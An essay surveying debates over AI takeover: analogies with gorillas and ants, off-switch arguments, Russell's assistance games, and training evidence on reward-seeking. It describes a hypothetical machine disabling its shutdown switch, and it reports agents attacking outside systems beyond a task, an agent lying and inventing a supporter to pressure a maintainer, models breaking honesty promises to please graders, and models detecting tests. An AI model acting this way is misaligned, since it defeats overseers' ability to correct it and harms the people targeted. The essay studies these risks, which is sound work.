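Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they disagree with people who fear superintelligence about where to intervene. Growing capabilities might give AI systems more power, which might lead to a loss of human control. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from becoming powerful. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as limiting each program's access to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit.

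*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply published online, argues that technology itself came from intelligence. It also objects to treating a person and an AI as one unit, because every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the person. There is a precedent in chess, where the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. He argued for years that these teams beat the best computers playing alone, but by around 2013 the human no longer contributed anything.

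Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' superiority at chess to speed, which they think matters in few other activities. They expect AI to far outdo people in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, such as forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests, they think the world is so unpredictable that trained humans are already close to the best possible performance. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), cites the prediction of protein structures, where human methods stalled at about 40 percent accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90, and proofs of theorems on which mathematicians had worked for years. In both fields, people were stuck for reasons other than speed. The reply also argues that there is no reason for the best possible performance to match the current human record. Someone looking for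 the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have picked professional pundits, but superforecasters, and then teams of them, later did better.

The evidence on forecasting so far is consistent with both sides' views. Language models probably now match superforecasters, which is better than many people expected but short of the clear superiority that Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will.

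In the chess example, a person who adds nothing to the moves can still decide whether to play, but only by relying on the machine's judgment about everything else. Calling the pair "a human with AI" doesn't settle which of them is deciding. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger point when they say that AI's power depends on what people let it do. Gorillas never decided which tools humans could have. The AI Futures Project agrees that restricting what AI can do is valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that AI will stay at that level.

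People might also give AI power voluntarily. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), observes that physicists do not run the world, and that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. Authority and trust get large numbers of people to work together, which one person's intelligence cannot do alone. Patel nevertheless thinks intelligence matters a great deal for groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but his country had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete human ones through ordinary commerce, which is a more likely route to AI control than a single machine outwitting everybody. It would also be harder to resist, because the owners would make money at each stage.

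### Why geniuses do not rule the world

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that if the brain determined how much a person can achieve, people with extraordinarily high IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. Because they don't, he concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain shouldn't be expected to either. He also wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape".

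Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that human geniuses are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, because all humans have nearly the same mental machinery. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favor the combination strongly. Complex machinery therefore has to be universal in a species that reproduces sexually, and Einstein can't have had much that other people lack. Nobody has observed a brain a hundred times the normal size that ran a million times faster. The mathematician John von Neumann's career would have been just as impressive whether or not such a brain could do astonishing things, so it is almost no evidence of what one could do.

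Yudkowsky adds that Chollet's reasoning would have led to wrong predictions in the past. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that humans would never walk on the Moon. No human could have reinvented all of Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

As for the child in the jungle, Yudkowsky compares human reasoning to sight. If an animal grows up without light, the visual part of its brain develops poorly, because the genes that build it rely on light being present. It still contains a lot of inherited machinery for seeing. Human children may likewise need other people around them to develop normal reasoning, but that wouldn't show that the reasoning is stored in their surroundings.

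The example of Go is a good answer to the claim that human geniuses reveal a ceiling on intelligence, but it gives less reason to believe that more intelligence would bring proportionally more power. A Go player only needs to think, whereas most of life also requires materials, allies and experimental results. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, mocks the neglect of these as "thinkism" in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Yudkowsky partly accepts this point. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, though that would still be an enormous lead over any rival.

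The strength of Chollet's observation as evidence also depends on how much people differ in ability. If Grace is right that human minds vary widely in what they can do, the fact that the most able people have so little extra power is stronger evidence against the idea that greater intelligence brings control.

### What "smarter" means

Kelly's more basic objection is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Intelligence has many dimensions, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus along a line. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to exceed people in many ways, but thinks no single system will do everything better, because improving one ability always means giving up some of another.

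Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's standard, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. That would be "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it. Carlsmith similarly argues that the quality of a house has many dimensions, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. The AI Futures Project recommends a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses reasoning like Kelly's to argue that no machine could be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume.

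These replies rebut Kelly's argument. A comparison across many dimensions can be obvious in extreme cases even when it is unclear in close ones, and one party can control another without being better at everything.

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) objects that people who cite the gorilla conclude that a smarter machine would be in charge without saying which abilities would give it power over people, or how it would use them against people who resist. Brock accepts that serious definitions of intelligence exist, including Chollet's, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Bostrom's, based on how well it finds means to its ends.

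If chimpanzees can have better short-term memory than humans, as in Russell's example, and still depend on humans, then some mental abilities bring control and others don't. Russell doesn't identify which ones do in his reply. Bostrom's definition comes closest to identifying them, but it risks making it true by definition that greater intelligence brings control. Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, and a friend pointed out that this would make the most powerful politicians the most intelligent people alive.

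Other writers have answered the first half of Brock's question. Ngo refers to the kinds of task humans use to maintain and exert control over the world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy, and asks whether AI could outperform the best humans at some set of these. People can test this standard, and it excludes both calculators and squirrels. The second half remains open. A system might be the best military strategist in the world and command no soldiers, and the people opposing it might have equally good AI advisers. Anyone arguing that ability would lead to control has to show what resources the system could use and who would oppose it, which a comparison with gorillas doesn't do.

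### The off switch

Bostrom argued in 2015 that a superintelligence could thwart the most obvious human response, which is to turn it off. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never flicked the off switch to humanity, given that "They certainly had reasons." He said humans do have an off switch, and pretended to choke to show the audience where it is. He explained that a human is an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. Russell similarly compares switching off a superintelligence to beating the Go program AlphaGo by "putting stones on the right squares". Placing a stone is easy, but winning is hard because AlphaGo has already taken its opponent's possible moves into account.

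Chimpanzees, however, were in a much worse position than people are. Squeezing a person's throat can stop that person, but humanity as a whole has never had an off switch. Carlsmith also stresses that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of the process that produces AI. They can install an off switch before a system is capable enough to interfere with it. Anyone in the right room could have stopped AlphaGo, for example, by pulling out a cable, which is an action outside the game of Go.

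Planning would help an AI most before anyone tried to unplug it. It could behave well until people depended on it too much to turn it off, or until it had copies running on computers its owners didn't know about. Whether it would have reason to do this depends on its goals.

The less intelligent side can sometimes win by giving up its freedom to choose. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a cleverer opponent, whose best remaining option is to swerve. People could similarly have a simple mechanism shut an AI down whenever it crossed a fixed limit, leaving no human whom the AI could persuade to prevent the shutdown. This would work only while the mechanism could reach every copy of the AI.

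## Whether an AI that people build is like a rival species

Even a superintelligence that could take control of people, and that no off switch could stop, would need a reason to act against them. The comparison with gorillas is weakest on this point. People decide how to train an AI, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans came to want and nobody designs the aliens in Russell's email. Writers who use the analogies accept this. Right after comparing people with gorillas in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that people have the advantage of building the AI. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, similarly concedes of the comparison with arriving aliens that "we get to build the aliens in question".

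The size of this advantage depends on how closely developers can control what they build. They choose the training data, the tasks and the scoring, and then an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the scores rise. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are much less able to design specific behaviors than they are with ordinary software: "you're sort of growing it". Developers find out how a model behaves by giving it a task and watching. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison than gorillas. Breeders shaped the temperament of a whole species without understanding its genes, but they also caused hip and breathing problems that nobody wanted.

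### Does a machine need a survival instinct?

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thinks stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was directing AI research at Facebook at the time, argued that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy unless people build these in. Evolution gives both views some support. Apes compete for rank, food and mates because their ancestors who competed successfully left more descendants. A machine has no such ancestors, so it could be extremely intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

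Russell quotes both men and replies that it makes no difference whether anyone builds such drives in. A machine will acquire them as subgoals because they help it achieve whatever goal it was given. A machine can't finish its task if it is switched off, even though being off isn't bad for it in itself. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton repeated the point in September 2026, warning that an AI's subgoals might lead it to want to get rid of people even if nobody had used it maliciously (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

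Russell mentions computing digits of pi as a possible objective. Suppose a machine's only goal is to compute as many digits as it can in a year, at a trillion a month. After six months its owners will decide whether to switch it off, and the machine estimates a one-half chance that they will. If it does nothing, it can expect to compute nine trillion digits, the average of twelve and six. If it could instead use one month to disable the switch, with certain success, it would compute eleven trillion. A machine that picks whatever yields the most digits will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death. With these numbers, it would do so whenever it estimated the chance of being switched off at more than one in six.

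The machine also has a reason to acquire more computers and electricity, because no number of digits would complete its goal. In this respect it resembles people who have nothing against gorillas but clear their forest to use the land.

But the example works only if the machine knows about the switch and plans months ahead. Its goal also has to be open-ended, because a machine told to compute a million digits and stop would finish before anyone reached for the switch. And the goal can't penalize tampering. If the designers subtracted three trillion digits for disabling the switch, the machine would score only eight trillion by disabling it, so it would leave the switch alone. It might still try to talk its owners out of using the switch, which the penalty doesn't cover.

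The machine also has to be good enough at tampering. If the owners would switch it off at once after a failed attempt, leaving it with nothing, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below two in eleven, or about 18 percent. A capable machine would therefore tamper in cases where a clumsy one with exactly the same goal would behave well. This makes it harder to judge a future superintelligence by how its weaker predecessors behave.

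LeCun is right that a machine's drives must come from somewhere, but a survival instinct isn't the only possible source. Russell's "any objective" is too strong, though, since a modest goal with a clear end gives a machine little reason to resist being switched off. It is also unclear how well the example fits language models, which contain no written goal that anyone can read.

Russell argues that a machine can understand that it is causing people problems without treating them as a reason to stop. He was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called it impossible for a program to be clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of goals that people had set it without understanding the problems it was causing them. Making a self-driving car a better driver, for example, doesn't cause it to start refusing to drive to addresses divisible by 17. In a small real example from July 2026, according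 to Axios, OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked an outside company's systems instead of solving the test. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it" and concluded that they should continue.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to remove the fixed goal. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), the machine's job is to give people what they want, but it starts out uncertain what that is and learns from what people do, request and forbid. The formal version is an "assistance game" between a human and a robot, in which the robot tries to maximize the human's reward but only the human knows what that reward is.

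A small calculation shows why such a robot might accept being switched off. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing her 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot instead proposes the plan and lets her control the switch, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, which is worth 6 points on average. The robot therefore gains by keeping its switch working, unlike the pi machine, which gained by disabling its own.

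The benefit shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision 30 percent of the time, leaving it to her is worth 3 points. At 40 percent it is worth 2, the same as going ahead without her. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer only while its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 95 percent sure of its plan, for example, would have reason to defer only if she was wrong less than 5 percent of the time. A superintelligence that had studied people for years might soon be less likely to be wrong than its owner, and then it would have no reason to defer. Russell claims only that an uncertain robot has a "nonnegative" incentive to let people switch it off, which means the incentive could be zero.

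Russell lists other difficulties. People often act against their own preferences, and a machine that assumed otherwise would conclude that anyone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so a machine might gradually mold people into wanting things that are easier to provide. Even if researchers solved these problems, somebody could still build an AI of the old kind.

In October 2026, Russell sounded more doubtful. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes him as saying, "I think it's about time". Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The kind of machine Russell proposes would have asked permission first.

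The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarizes the interview. Russell called it unattainable to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what they want, and he regretted having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014. Contrary to what the headlines suggest, he was not giving up on the remedy, which depends on the machine not knowing exactly what people want. He rejects the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run, and he wants governments to certify models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.

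### Servants, partners and fellow creatures

Even a machine that sincerely tried to serve people might do it badly if it were far more intelligent than they are. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter in a 2026 collection on AI ethics, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, judged by the ants' own concepts. The chapter presents the results as seven short memoirs by the humans.

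In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They never study anything else, so when a disease arrives they can only watch the colonies die. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them and release them next to the ants. Later memoirs add safeguards. Humans who may only give information can't explain infection to an ant. Humans limited to actions an ant would recognize lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use a fungicide, so many colonies collapse. In the sixth memoir, the Ant Hill is sacred, and humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is.

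The last memoir tests an approach like Russell's. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies ants to work out what they would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the options would no longer be much like an ant.

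None of these humans is a rival to the ants, so the chapter shows that avoiding conflict wouldn't be enough for a good outcome. But some of the failures are much worse than others. Conitzer describes only the anteater farms as worse for the ants than having no humans. The ants of the sixth memoir are safer than any real ants, and gorillas might be better off under the same arrangement. Conitzer also admits that the analogy is "very much broken", because ants didn't create humans, and that much of it relies on ants being unable to understand what is happening. People could still usefully take part in a superintelligence's decisions if they could follow its reasoning with enough time and help.

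Unequal species can also live together peacefully without one serving the other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism. In parts of Africa, a wild bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. The people break the nest open for the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Neither has to care about the other, and the bird benefits even though people are far more intelligent. AI and people might have a similar relationship. AI depends on people to generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its machines, and people have good reason to keep useful AI running.

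Mutualism lasts only while each side offers something that the other can't get more easily elsewhere. Horses worked alongside people for thousands of years, and people fed and sheltered them in return. Once tractors and cars could do the work, the number of horses in rich countries fell sharply. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. This can happen even though, as economists point out, someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade because nobody has time to do everything. A superintelligence with its own robots and power stations might likewise find that people's work wasn't worth what they needed in return, and if it could control people, it wouldn't have to trade for what they owned.

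Many of the remaining horses survive because people like them. Carlsmith is interested in this kind of regard, and thinks the words "tool" and "competitor" leave out part of what inventing a new species involves. His example is the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which a diver visits an octopus every day until she trusts him enough to ride on his hand. He would like people to approach AI with some of the same gentleness, and to take seriously the possibility that some AIs will be "fellow creatures" whose interests matter morally.

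Carlsmith contrasts this with a second film, *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan bears he loved and refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Treadwell's affection for the bears was real, but it was no evidence that they felt any for him. Carlsmith expects this mistake to be easier to make with AI, because developers train AIs to seem human and an AI may have reasons to seem friendlier than it is. Treating an AI as a fellow creature may be the right thing to do, but it doesn't protect people from a misaligned one.

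### Evidence from training

An alarming recent forecast of conflict, by Paul Christiano, doesn't depend on any of these animals. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI progress would be gradual, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. He puts the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published a few days later, he said the risk in the next year alone was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He has just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

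The percentages are one expert's judgment, but the reasoning behind them can be tested. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Field reports that he and Hinton, who spoke at the same event, now regard it as a temporary fix because it rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping. A system can learn to pursue the score, which gives it a reason to deceive people whenever deception scores better. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public site. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and invented a supporter to put pressure on him. Hinton remarked that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, but that is a point about control. Christiano's reason for expecting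 conflict is based on how AI is trained and doesn't depend on a comparison with apes.

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model's goal is to help or to get a high score, because both goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught the other the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

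An early version of o3 broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The late version looked very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but this was poor evidence of what it would do otherwise. Later versions also sided more often with the grader against users or developers on trivial matters of coding style.

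This is a better answer to LeCun than the pi machine because it involves a real model and a tendency that nobody meant to build in. But it is not yet rivalry. The late version of o3 behaved as if it wanted approval, and a model like that will do what people want as long as the grader rewards it. The danger comes when the grader is wrong, when no grader is present, or when the model is capable enough to take over the grading. Companies also give released models safety training, which these versions lacked, but Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings.

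A more direct check for rivalry would be to give a model a tempting chance to sabotage its own safety monitoring. A reckless AI that already saw its overseers as rivals would probably fail this test, but a more careful one might pass. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize an experiment as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want, so passing is weaker evidence against rivalry when the model knows it is being watched.
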